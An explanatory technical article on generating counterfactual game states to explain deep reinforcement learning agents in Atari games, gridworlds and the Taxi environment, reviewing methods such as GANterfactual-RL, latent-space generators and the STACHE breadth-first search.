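# Generating counterfactual game states to explain deep reinforcement learning agents

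## What a counterfactual game state is

A counterfactual game state is a game situation altered as little as possible so that a trained game-playing program would choose a different action. Researchers generate these states to explain programs that learned to play by trial and error and that choose actions using a neural network, whose workings people can't simply read. Most of this research uses Atari 2600 video games or small grid-shaped test worlds.

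*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pacman, a maze game in which the player eats pills and avoids ghosts. The program does not take the fastest path to a pill in the top right corner, and an onlooker cannot tell why. It may be avoiding the ghost in the maze, or it may not have recognised the shortest path. The counterfactual state is the same scene without the ghost. In that state, the program turns right and takes the fastest path, which shows that it can find the path and that its detour depended on the ghost. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from Space Invaders, where deleting one enemy changes the program's choice from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

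Other methods highlight the parts of the screen that influenced a decision, such as a ghost. A counterfactual state shows what would have to happen to the ghost for the program to act differently, which highlighting doesn't show. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and repeats an earlier judgment that counterfactual methods are under-represented in the field. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, write that earlier applications were limited to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari. Their own test case is a simulated bike-sharing system.

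### Agents, states and frames

The agent is the program that plays the game, and reinforcement learning is the method that trains it. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and picks an action *a*. The game's transition rule then determines the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, and the agent receives a reward, typically the points it has just scored. Training pushes the agent towards actions that earn more reward in the long run. The result is a policy π, a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy. Some networks output action probabilities. Others, such as the widely used Deep Q-Network (DQN), estimate the future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

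Atari research uses the Arcade Learning Environment, an emulator of the console with dozens of games. The joystick and fire button allow 18 actions, but many games need fewer. Space Invaders has six meaningful actions, and Huber and colleagues reduced Pacman's to five for their study.

The word "state" can mean the game's internal state, the frame on the screen, or the agent's input. The internal state includes the console's 128 bytes of memory (*Learning to Play*, 2026), as well as registers and timers. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues note in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) that the memory and the joystick input are enough to infer what the emulator does next. The frame is 160 pixels wide and 210 high. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the preprocessing that most later work copies, which shrinks each frame to 84 by 84 grey pixels and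 stacks the last four. The agent therefore receives a frame stack of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

The stack is needed because a single frame doesn't show motion. In Pong, one frame looks the same whether the ball is approaching or moving away, and the right action depends on the ball's direction. Four consecutive frames let the network work out direction and, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, approximate velocity. Because even the stack may be incomplete, researchers who want to be strict call it an observation, meaning partial information about the true state.

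The generated picture is usually a single frame, while the agent needs four. Olson and colleagues give their agent the current frame and the three before it, but train their image-generating network on the current frame only. Huber and colleagues do the same, and they stack four copies of a generated frame to test how the agent responds to it. Because the stack shows no motion, a ghost approaching Pacman and a ghost moving away become the same input, so the agent may respond differently to the copies than to the same scene in play.

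### The definition as an optimisation problem

Call the situation to be explained the query state *s*, and the different action that the explanation should produce the target action *a′*. The counterfactual state is then the solution *s′* of

$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

where *d* is some measure of distance between two states. If the user has no particular alternative in mind, the condition weakens to π(*s′*) ≠ π(*s*): any other action will do.

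The formulation comes from work on automated decisions about people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from a loan applicant who learns that the bank refused because of an annual income of £30,000, and that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant needs to know nothing about the inside of the model. Borrowing a phrase from philosophy, Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal explanation as the "closest possible world" in which the decision comes out differently. To find it they turn the usual training procedure around. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights; the search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the example:

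$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here *x* is the original input, *f* the model and *y′* the desired output. The first term penalises outputs that differ from *y′*, and the second penalises moving away from *x*. The search starts from a random *x′*, minimises the two terms together, raises λ to penalise missing the target more heavily, and repeats until the output is close enough to *y′*. Different random starts can lead to different counterfactuals, which Wachter and colleagues consider useful because several distinct ones may be more informative to a person than the single nearest one.

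The results depend heavily on the choice of *d*. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race, which the data code as 0 or 1. With plain squared distance, the search produced races such as 0.9 and −0.3. After they forced race to be 0 or 1, it produced a grade average of −1.6 for a student who had 3.7. Both answers solve the equation, but neither describes a possible student. Rescaling each variable by how much it normally varies brought the grades back into a sensible range. Games have the same problem on a larger scale, because the variables in a frame are pixels, not objects such as ghosts and pills.

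Wachter and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual reveals only some of the factors a decision depends on. If the nearest counterfactual changes an applicant's race, the decision depended on race, but it may still have depended on race even if that counterfactual leaves race unchanged. Similarly, in Pacman, a counterfactual that removes one ghost and leaves a second in place does not show that the agent ignores the second.

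### What changes when the model is an agent

Many counterfactual methods for image classifiers use the classifier's labelled training set to learn what realistic inputs look like, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such set because it gathers its own experience as it plays. Researchers usually create one by recording the agent's play and labelling each frame with the action it chose. The agent's strategy also has no ground truth. Huber and colleagues point out that the reward specifies the goal only indirectly, so an optimal strategy can still look strange to a person.

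Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, raise the more basic objection that an agent's decisions form sequences, and the reason for one decision may lie several steps away. In their gridworld example, the agent must open a lock with a key of matching colour. It moves right because it picked up the blue key earlier and the blue lock is on the right. They would widen the definition so that a counterfactual may change the agent's goal or its preference between objectives as well as the features of the state, and the desired outcome may be a different plan instead of a single different action. They also argue that closeness between states should account for time, since two states can look alike but be many steps apart in play.

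How much this restriction matters depends on the agent. The standard Atari agent computes its action only from a stack of four frames, so its past can affect the present choice only through what those frames contain. The question "what would have to look different?" can therefore be answered completely in pixels for a single action, but not for a plan. Olson and colleagues acknowledge this restriction and leave the long-term effects of a policy to later work.

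Chance is another difference. The original console had no source of randomness, and Machado and colleagues warn that an agent can score well on a fully deterministic emulator by memorising one good sequence of actions. They recommend "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one. With sticky actions or dice, the same moves can lead to different states, so a sequence of moves may lead from the query state to the counterfactual state only with some probability.

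### What makes a counterfactual state good

The optimisation problem names two aims, and the literature has added others. Validity asks whether the agent really does choose the target action in the new state. Proximity concerns the size of the total change. Sparsity concerns how many pixels or features changed at all, which can come apart from proximity: dimming the whole screen by a hair touches every pixel and adds up to little, while painting in a ghost touches few pixels and changes each of them a lot. (Papers compute these with different formulas, and for sparsity some count a high score as good and others a low one.)

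Plausibility means that the state looks like the real game and obeys its rules. One rule in Gajcin and colleagues' bike-sharing system is that a station may not hold more bikes than its capacity. Reachability concerns whether play could lead from the query state to the counterfactual state, and in how many actions. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation needs reachability. A Pacman maze with one fewer ghost may be unreachable from the query state and still be enough to answer the onlooker's question.

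### Why editing the pixels directly fails

The search of Wachter and colleagues succeeds far too easily when applied directly to a game frame, making small changes to its pixels until the agent's action changes. Machine learning researchers already called the results adversarial examples: inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network give a different answer. Wachter and colleagues call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

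*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the effect on agents trained with three different algorithms to play four Atari games. The method computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would move the network away from its preferred action, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that does so. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 was often enough to cut the agent's score by half or more. Ordinary 8-bit images store brightness in steps of 1/255, about 0.004, so a shift of 0.001 is lost in rounding. The altered frame, saved as an 8-bit image, is therefore identical to the original, and a person comparing the two could not see why the action changed.

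A different distance measure can make the method's results more informative, but not reliably. When Huang and colleagues limited the summed change, which favours large alterations to a few pixels, the best attack on a Pong agent drew a "fake" ball below the real one. That comes close to an explanation, as it suggests that the agent steers by a bright blob at that spot. But Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, found a case in Breakout, the game of bouncing a ball against a brick wall, where altering one pixel switched the action from right to left. They did this without access to the network's weights. They used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate changes and keeps the best, to search for a position and a brightness, and they used the policy's output probabilities to tell when the preferred action was no longer the most probable. Changing that single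 pixel gives a valid counterfactual, and nearly the sparsest one possible, but it doesn't show how balls, paddles or bricks affect the agent's choice.

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Korkmaz that even state-of-the-art robust Atari agents are still vulnerable to certain perturbations.

Pixel search goes wrong because the game can draw only a tiny fraction of the possible pictures, as a rough count shows. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the emulator, describes a frame as 160 × 210 pixels of 7 bits each, which allows 2 to the power of 235,200 different pictures. The console's 128 bytes of memory can take at most 2 to the power of 1,024 configurations, and registers and joystick input add far too few to make up the difference. Almost every picture that differs slightly from a real frame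 is therefore one the game could never draw. The agent never saw such pictures in training, so training has not shaped its response to them.

The Contrastive Explanation Method was a serious attempt to keep pixel search under control. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, developed it for classifiers. Part of its output is the "pertinent negative", a feature whose absence is necessary for the decision. Doctors reason this way when a patient has a cough and fever but no chills, which points to flu over pneumonia. In an image of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top that would turn the digit into a 5. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual. The method looks for a change δ to the image *x₀* that minimises

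$$c\,f(x_0,\delta) + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\,\lVert x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The term *f* falls as another class overtakes the original. The two middle terms keep the change sparse and small. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it. An autoencoder trained only on digits restores digits well and other images badly, so a large restoration error is a sign that the altered image no longer looks like a digit.

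Olson and colleagues tried pertinent negatives on Atari frames as a possible baseline for an experiment with human raters. Despite an extensive search over the method's settings, the output was either identical to the query state or covered in scattered specks they call "snow". They judged the results too poor to use and attributed them to the high dimensionality of Atari images. The formula suggests how both failures could arise: with a small *c*, changing nothing minimizes the objective, and with a larger *c*, adversarial speckle that flips the action does. Pertinent negatives can only add to an image, so they also could not have removed the ghost from the dark background in the Pacman example. This is one team's trial of a rival method, and they report no success rate, but the result is consistent with what the adversarial attacks would lead one to expect.

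### Networks that draw frames

Most later methods for Atari frames therefore generate the pixels with a network that has learned what the game looks like. The simplest such network is the autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a frame into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the frame from that list. The two are trained to make the rebuilt frame match the original. The list is too short to store individual pixels (16 numbers in the main encoder of Olson and colleagues), so it has to record broader facts about the scene. The space of all such lists is called the latent space. To alter a frame, a method encodes it, changes the numbers slightly and decodes the result. This may move or remove an enemy, where a pixel search would have produced specks.

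Training frames do not fill the latent space evenly, so a shifted code can land in a "hole", a region that no real frame maps to, where the decoder produces unrealistic pictures. The common fix is to add a term to the training loss that makes the codes of real frames follow a fixed, smooth distribution, which leaves fewer holes.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce realistic images by training two networks against each other. The discriminator is trained to distinguish real images from generated ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. As the discriminator gets better at detecting flaws such as stray specks and smeared sprites, the generator has to produce frames that resemble the game. Adversarial training also works on latent codes. A discriminator is trained to predict the agent's action from the code, and the encoder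 is trained to leave that information out, so that a method can supply a different action when it redraws the frame.

Neither kind of training alone makes the agent choose the target action. A decoder can generate a flawless Space Invaders screen for which the agent still chooses its original action, so each method also has to use the agent's policy at some point.

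## Choosing the frame, the alternative action and the data

Before generating a counterfactual state, someone has to choose the frame to explain and the alternative action. If the method learns from recorded play, they also have to choose the training data. These choices matter a lot because the people who judge an agent see so little of its play. Huber and colleagues showed their participants five frames per agent, although one of their Pacman agents survives for about 6,490 steps in an average game.

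### Which frame to explain

Olson, Neal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, imagine a person who watches a replay and chooses the query states by asking for a counterfactual at key moments. An experiment needs a rule for choosing them, because researchers who pick frames by hand can pick the ones that make their method look good.

Their rule uses entropy, which measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the actions:

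$$H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

Space Invaders has six actions, so entropy ranges from 0, when the agent is certain, to log 6 ≈ 1.79, when all six are equally likely. In their 2021 study, Olson and colleagues chose frames where the agent was uncertain and kept them at least ten time steps apart to avoid filling the set with near-identical frames. The 2019 version excluded only the two time steps after each chosen frame.

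Uncertain frames suit the generator because when the agent is nearly tied between two actions, a small change should tip it, and the counterfactual state can stay close to the query state. But viewers then see the agent at its most hesitant, often when little is at stake. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car on an empty highway, where slowing down or drifting slightly to one side makes no difference, whereas if a car in front slams on its brakes, only one response will do. The paper calls the second situation a critical state, and one of its definitions requires entropy below a threshold. The 2019 paper cites this work as the precedent for its entropy rule, but a preference for uncertain decisions selects the frames that Huang and colleagues would leave out.

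How well entropy indicates which decisions matter depends on how the agent was trained. Huang and colleagues used an algorithm that rewards the agent for acting randomly as well as for doing well, so it learns to randomise where the choice matters little. An agent trained only for reward can become almost deterministic, and its entropy then differs little between frames. Even for their own agents, they found value estimates more reliable, because a policy can raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of the environment. Anyone applying the entropy rule to a DQN agent must first convert its value estimates into probabilities.

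HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that Amir and Amir published in 2018 for summarising an agent's play, works from the value estimates directly. Write *Q(s, a)* for the future reward the agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s*. The importance of a state is then

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The formula comes from research on one agent teaching another, where the teacher can give only a few demonstrations. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates it with Pacman. The score is low in a corridor where going left or right leads to much the same future. It is high when an edible blue ghost is within reach on one side, or when a dangerous ghost is next to Pacman and one wrong move would lose a life.

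In the original settings, the agent plays 50 games and the summary keeps five short clips at least 50 steps apart. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-Div adds variety by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replacing that one only if the new state scores higher. A lower-scoring state can therefore stay in the summary if it looks different enough. Huber and colleagues used this variant to choose the five frames for each Pacman agent.

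These rules favour dramatic frames, and sometimes obvious ones. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the same formula to a miniature Pacman and found high scores where Pacman stands right next to food, since eating it and walking away differ so much in value. Such frames show that the agent eats food beside it, but little about how it finds its way there. In *RACCER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) had a similar problem in a gridworld where the agent must shoot a dragon. The plain algorithm returned mostly states in which the right action was to shoot, so they changed it to include states with a wider range of values.

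A single terrible action also makes a state "important" under this formula, which matters for counterfactuals. Suppose four moves are worth 10 each and a fifth is worth −50. The gap is 60, although the agent is indifferent between four of its five options. Asking why it went left and not up would explain almost nothing, and the reason it avoided the fifth move is obvious. Huang and colleagues' value-based definition subtracts the average value instead of the worst one, which gives 12 here. Gajcin and colleagues still used the best-to-worst gap to choose 100 of the 306 states in their bike-sharing test.

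Viewers don't reliably correct for what a selection leaves out. Huang and colleagues showed 72 people either different sets of critical states from Pong or just a summary statistic. One set included a frame in which the agent made the wrong move, and people who saw it trusted the agent much less. Another set lacked a critical state that should have been there, which was a sign that the agent would probably miss balls coming from above, but the omission did not significantly lower people's ratings.

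As far as the published studies show, nobody has run the same counterfactual experiment under two selection rules, so the size of the bias is unknown. Olson, Neal and colleagues call for deeper investigation of how to select query states. Until someone does that, a mixture seems safer than any one rule, with some frames chosen for a large gap, some for an uncertain decision, and some at random from ordinary play.

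### Which action to ask about

Sometimes the viewer supplies the target action by asking, for example, why the agent didn't go right. When the viewer hasn't asked a question, researchers have used several rules to choose the action.

For a given target action, the method Olson and colleagues used in their 2019 study looks for a small shift in a compressed code of the agent's internal activity that makes that action more likely. As the alternative action, they chose the one that needed the *largest* shift, excluding "do nothing". This probably gives viewers a conspicuous difference to look at, but it passes over the action that the agent nearly took, which may be the one a viewer most wants to know about. It also fits poorly with the entropy rule, because the procedure can select a frame where the agent is close to choosing either of two actions and then generate a counterfactual for a third.

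Other teams chose the alternative action by hand. For their Space Invaders examples, Huber and colleagues chose the complete opposite of the original action. In every gridworld state of their user study, Gajcin and Dusparic asked about the same two actions, SHOOT and CHOP (which clears a tree or wall), because these made for the most interesting play. They showed only two alternatives to avoid overloading participants.

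Choosing the alternative action takes more care in Pacman, because the game ignores "do nothing" and any move into a wall. If Pacman is running right along a corridor and the agent outputs "up", Pacman keeps running right. A counterfactual state for "up" could therefore change the agent's output without changing Pacman's visible movement. Huber and colleagues restricted the target to moves that have an effect. In a corridor, the target was to turn around. At an intersection, they drew a new direction at random, excluding a turn back. They had already removed combined moves such as "up and right", whose effect depends on the situation and is hard to explain to participants. A random draw can't favour the generator, but with one counterfactual per frame, it may easily miss the move the viewer wants explained.

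For bike sharing, Gajcin and colleagues accepted any action other than the original. An action specifies a source station, a destination and a number of bikes, so five stations and up to ten bikes give roughly 250 combinations, too many to ask about one by one. But accepting any other action also lets trivial differences count. A state where the agent would move six bikes instead of seven qualifies, but it explains almost nothing about why the agent chose those two stations.

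For some target actions, no sensible counterfactual state exists. Gajcin and Dusparic describe a gridworld state with the dragon in the rightmost column. A well-trained agent never needs to move left there, so it won't reach a state in which it chooses LEFT, however long it plays on. Most of the questions their search through the game couldn't answer were of this kind. A generator that can redraw the whole grid might put the dragon on the other side, but that gives the agent a different problem and is hardly a small change. A generative network returns a picture even when the question has no sensible answer, and the viewer can't tell this from the picture. Recorded play makes such targets easy to check for. If the agent never takes the target action in situations resembling the query state, the target needs replacing.

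### Which frames to learn from

Olson, Neal and colleagues trained their frame-generating networks while their agent played for 40 million steps, with some random moves mixed in. Huber and colleagues object that this gives little control over the data. Consecutive frames are so alike that they can bias training. A trained agent also tends to repeat a few good routes, so the same frames recur often. It uses some actions far more than others, so the data contains few examples of the rare ones.

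Their alternative, which they used to train a GAN, starts by recording the agent while it makes a random move 20% of the time. Each game also opens with a random number of "do nothing" moves, up to 30. The random moves push the agent off its usual routes into situations it would otherwise seldom meet. The researchers then drop every frame at which the move itself was random, because its label would record a roll of the dice and not a decision by the agent. (One could also keep the frame and label it with the action the agent preferred, an option they don't discuss.)

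Next they remove duplicate frames, then discard frames from the common actions until the actions are balanced. Finally, they split the data into training and test sets, holding out 10% of each action's frames for the Pacman tests. Removing duplicates before the split matters because otherwise the same frame could end up in both sets, and the test would partly measure memorization.

Huber and colleagues train the GAN on colour frames because people will look at the results, even though the agent receives shrunken grey ones. They also correct for flickering objects on the Atari screen and crop out the score and remaining lives, which would have shown participants which agent was doing better.

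They sampled 400,000 states per agent and hoped to keep about 200,000, the size of the face-image collection for which the GAN's design had been tuned. Their three Pacman agents had different rewards. The blue-ghost agent learned from the normal game score, the power-pill agent earned points only for power pills, and the fear-ghosts agent got 1 point for every step in which no ghost killed it. The cleaning affected them very differently:

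| Pacman agent | States left of 400,000 | States per action, if equally divided | Average survival in steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blue-ghost | 230,450 | 46,090 | 708 |
| Power-pill | 277,045 | 55,409 | 696 |
| Fear-ghosts | 40,580 | 8,116 | 6,490 |

The fear-ghosts agent lost nine tenths of its data. Huber and colleagues don't report how much each step removed, but many of the frames were probably duplicates. The agent survives about nine times as long as the others and scores the fewest points, so it probably spends much of its time in similar places while the maze around it hardly changes. Balancing can then increase the loss, because each of the five actions can keep only as many frames as the rarest one has.

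To test whether the cleaning helped, Huber and colleagues trained a second GAN for the blue-ghost agent without these steps and evaluated it on the clean test set. The second GAN changed the agent's action to the target less often, with validity falling from 0.59 to 0.45, even though it altered more of each picture. Sparsity, here the share of pixel values left unchanged, fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Proximity and speed stayed about the same.

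This is decent evidence that the steps help when used together, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes. The experiment covers one agent in one game and drops all the steps at once, so most of the gain might come from balancing or from removing duplicates. The test set was also drawn evenly from all actions, which favours a network trained on balanced data. The difference could be smaller on frames with their natural mix of actions.

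The Space Invaders results suggest that full cleaning isn't always necessary. To stay comparable with the earlier work, Huber and colleagues neither balanced this game's data nor removed duplicates within the training set, yet validity for the normal agent reached 0.70, higher than for any Pacman agent. They did keep the training and test sets separate, by taking 500 test states per action and deleting every copy of them from the training data. Removing these 3,000 states and their duplicates reduced the data from 400,000 states to 382,989.

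Cleaning the data also can't fix an agent whose decisions are erratic. Gajcin and Dusparic trained a gridworld agent for a tenth of the usual time and found that only 47% of the GAN's pictures obeyed the game's rules, compared with 76% for the fully trained agent. They had expected problems because a partly trained agent chooses partly at random, which makes it hard for a network to learn what distinguishes the frames for one action from those for another. But validity fell only from 0.58 to 0.55, so in this gridworld the shorter training mainly made the states less realistic.

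### Checklist before generating

- Fix the rule for choosing query states in advance, and add some ordinary frames to whatever it selects.
- Confirm that the target action would have a visible effect in the query state.
- Count how often the agent takes the target action in similar recorded states. If it never does, ask about another action.
- Label frames only with the agent's own decisions, never with random moves.
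- Remove duplicates before splitting off the test set.
- Record how many frames each cleaning step removes, separately for each action.
- Test on the natural mix of actions as well as on a balanced one.

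## Finding a counterfactual by lookup or exact search

The simplest way to get a counterfactual state is to look one up in a recording of the agent's play. Olson and colleagues used this method as the baseline in their 2021 experiment with people, where it helped participants less than generated frames did. They stored 25 million frames, each with the agent's action and the frame's latent vector, which is its compressed code inside the agent's network. To explain a query state, the method searches the stored frames in which the agent acted differently and returns the one with the closest latent vector. If the user has named a target action, it searches only frames with that action.

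Looking up a stored frame avoids the failures of pixel editing. The game drew the frame, so it has no specks and shows a state the game allows. The agent actually chose the other action there, provided the recording leaves out random moves. The frames before it are real too, so keeping the whole frame stack gives the agent real motion instead of four copies of a still picture.

A recording of the agent's play often contains nothing close to the query state. Suppose a viewer of Space Invaders wants to know whether one particular enemy made the agent shoot. The ideal answer is the same screen without that enemy, but the recording contains it only if that exact situation came up in play. The game starts with 36 enemies, each of which may be alive or dead, so there are about 69 billion patterns before counting the positions of the ship and the shots. Most of these patterns never come up, but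 25 million frames will still miss many single-enemy changes. The closest stored frame therefore tends to differ from the query in several ways at once, and the viewer can't tell which of them changed the action. Recording more play helps only slowly, because a trained agent keeps repeating its usual routes. It also takes a lot of storage, since 25 million grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels already take up about 176 gigabytes uncompressed.

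Measuring closeness between latent vectors adds to the problem. The network learned to keep information that helps it choose actions, so two screens that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same vector. Comparing pixels would fix that and make the method model-agnostic, but a shot covers only a few pixels, so it would barely affect the measured distance.

Close examples are also scarce outside games. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, measured this shortage in 20 standard datasets used to test classifiers. They compared cases on opposite sides of a decision and called a pair good if it differed in at most two features. One dataset is used to predict whether a drinker is over the alcohol limit. For a man who drank six units in an hour, a good counterfactual is the same man drinking them over an hour and a half, while a bad one is a woman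 who drank 6.5 units over three hours on a full stomach. The share of good pairs rounded to zero in 17 of the 20 datasets and exceeded 1% only in the alcohol data, where it was 1.5%.

These percentages make lookup seem somewhat worse than it is, because a query needs only one good partner. In the alcohol data, 1.5% of 19 million pairs would give every case dozens of partners if spread evenly. In datasets where the share is close to zero, though, lookup will fail for any case that has no good partner, whichever distance measure it uses.

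Keane and Smyth's remedy is to reuse the pattern of an existing good pair. The pair shows which features can change together and what values they can take. Their method applies a similar change to the new case and checks the result with the model. It needs features that a program can change one at a time, such as the number of drinks or the hours spent drinking. In some games, states have such features, and a program can try the possible changes in order of size without using recordings.

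### Searching outward from the query state

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, do exactly that for agents in small, discrete worlds. Their method needs a factored state, which is a short list of variables that each have a meaning. A numerical factor has an order, like a row number. A categorical factor, like a colour, has only equal or unequal values. The distance between two states *s* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) and *s′* = (*x′*₁, …, *x′*ₖ) adds up both kinds:

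$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{I}(x_j \neq x'_j)$$

The symbol 𝕀 equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. Moving something by three rows counts as a change of 3, and replacing red with any other colour counts as a change of 1.

Two states are neighbours if they are the smallest possible distance apart, normally 1. Linking all neighbours turns the set of states into a graph, and the method explores it by breadth-first search, which visits everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on:

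1. Put the query state in a queue.
2. Take the first state from the queue and get the agent's action there.
3. If the action is the original one, add the state to the robustness region and put its unvisited neighbours at the end of the queue.
4. If the action is different, record the state as a counterfactual and don't go beyond it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty, then keep the recorded counterfactuals with the smallest distance from the query state.

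The robustness region is the set of states that the search can reach from the query state through single-unit changes that never alter the agent's action. A state with the same action is excluded if every path to it passes through a state with a different action. Elashkin and Grumberg present the region together with the nearest counterfactuals because the region shows which changes don't affect the decision.

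The method is model-agnostic. It queries the agent itself at every state, so the actions it reports are the ones the agent would take. But it assumes the policy is deterministic, meaning the agent always picks the same action in the same state.

The search also always finds the nearest counterfactual. Suppose the nearest state with a different action is at distance 4. Changing the factors one unit at a time gives a path to it through states at distances 1, 2 and 3. The agent must choose its original action in all three, since otherwise one of them would be a nearer counterfactual. The search therefore passes through them and reaches the counterfactual in four steps. The same argument holds for every state tied for nearest, so the method returns all of them.

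That argument relies on two conditions. First, every combination of factor values must count as a state, or the path might have a gap. Elashkin and Grumberg ensure this by defining the state space as all the combinations. Second, the numerical factors must change in steps of the same size. If a ship's position changed in ones and the score only in tens, two states with different scores would never be neighbours, so the search would never change the score. Rescaling the score fixes this, but someone has to notice the mismatch first.

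### A taxi decision worked by hand

Taxi is a standard test world in Gymnasium, a collection of reinforcement learning environments. It uses a five-by-five grid. According to the Farama Foundation's *Taxi* documentation, a passenger waits at one of four coloured landmarks, and the agent must drive there, pick the passenger up, drive to another landmark and drop the passenger off. The agent loses 1 point for each step, earns 20 for a successful delivery, and loses 10 for trying to pick up or drop off in the wrong place.

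Elashkin and Grumberg write a state as (row, column, passenger, destination). Row and column are numerical and run from 0 to 4. Passenger and destination are categorical, with 0 for Red, 1 for Green, 2 for Yellow and 3 for Blue, and the passenger can also be 4, for "in taxi". That makes 25 × 5 × 4 = 500 states. The environment encodes each state as one number from 0 to 499, which would be useless for measuring distance because consecutive numbers can represent very different states. States 3 and 4, for example, differ in both the passenger's location and the destination.

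In the state (0,0,0,2), the taxi is at the Red landmark in the top left corner, where the passenger is waiting to go to Yellow, at the bottom left. The best action is Pickup, and the fully trained agent chooses it. For each of the state's nine neighbours, the table gives the best action, worked out from the map, and whether the trained agent still chooses Pickup.

| Neighbour | What changed | Best action | Still Pickup? |
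|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0,1) | Destination is Green | Pickup | Yes |
| (0,0,0,3) | Destination is Blue | Pickup | Yes |
| (0,0,0,0) | Destination is Red | None | No |
| (1,0,0,2) | Taxi is one row down | North | No |
| (0,1,0,2) | Taxi is one column right | West | No |
| (0,0,1,2) | Passenger is at Green | South or East | No |
| (0,0,2,2) | Passenger is at Yellow | None | No |
| (0,0,3,2) | Passenger is at Blue | South or East | No |
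| (0,0,4,2) | Passenger is in the taxi | South | No |

Elashkin and Grumberg found a robustness region of three states that differ only in the destination. These are the query state and, presumably, the first two rows of the table. The other seven neighbours are then all nearest counterfactuals, at distance 1. Together they show that the agent picks up because the taxi and the passenger are in the same place, whatever the destination. A single counterfactual could not have shown that the destination is irrelevant.

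Changing the destination to Red does not give a fourth state in the region, even though the taxi and the passenger stay where they were. In that state the passenger has already arrived. According to the Farama Foundation, it can appear only after a successful delivery, when the episode is over. The agent never had to act there in training, so its response is probably accidental. The same goes for the state in which the passenger is waiting at Yellow to go to Yellow, which never occurs at all. These two of the seven counterfactuals therefore show very little about what the agent learned.

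Searching the whole region takes 22 queries to the agent, one for each of the three states in it and the 19 that border it. For larger problems, Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shortened version, STACHE-CUTOFF, which stops once it has checked every state at the distance of the first counterfactual. Here it takes ten queries, one for the query state and one for each neighbour. It finds the same seven counterfactuals but doesn't map the rest of the region.

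The guarantee covers only the question "what would make the agent do anything else?" Suppose a user asks why the agent didn't drop the passenger off. A competent agent drops off at Red in state (0,0,4,0), where the passenger is in the taxi and the destination is Red. This state is at distance 2, but the search never reaches it, because both paths to it pass through a state where the agent no longer chooses Pickup, either (0,0,4,2) or (0,0,0,0), and the search doesn't go beyond such states. To answer questions about a particular target action, the search would have to continue through states with other actions until it found the target. The program would be easy to change, but it would no longer save work by stopping at the edge of the region.

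### What the regions show about training

Elashkin and Grumberg compared three versions of a DQN agent: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. In the pickup state, the untrained agent chooses North, which drives the taxi into the wall, and the region has nine states with no obvious connection. After half the training, the agent chooses Pickup and the region has three states, the same number as at the end of training.

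In another state, (0,1,2,1), the taxi is in the top row and the passenger is waiting at Yellow in the bottom left corner. The half-trained agent chooses North, into the wall again, and the region contains only the query state because each of the ten possible one-unit changes alters the action. The fully trained agent correctly drives South, and the region grows to 125 states, a quarter of the state space.

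From these cases they conclude that training shrinks the regions for actions that need precision, such as Pickup, and enlarges those for ordinary driving. This is plausible, given the penalty for a wrong pickup, but the evidence is weak. The drop from nine to three is between a region for North and a region for Pickup, so it doesn't show that a Pickup region shrank. The number didn't change between half and full training, where both agents choose Pickup. The growth from 1 to 125 is also between regions for two different actions, and each pattern comes from a single state.

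A better comparison would be with the size the region should have. An ideal taxi agent picks up the passenger in exactly 12 of the states that occur in play, three at each of the four landmarks, because each pickup has three possible destinations. These states form four separate regions of three, so the trained agent's region is the right size.

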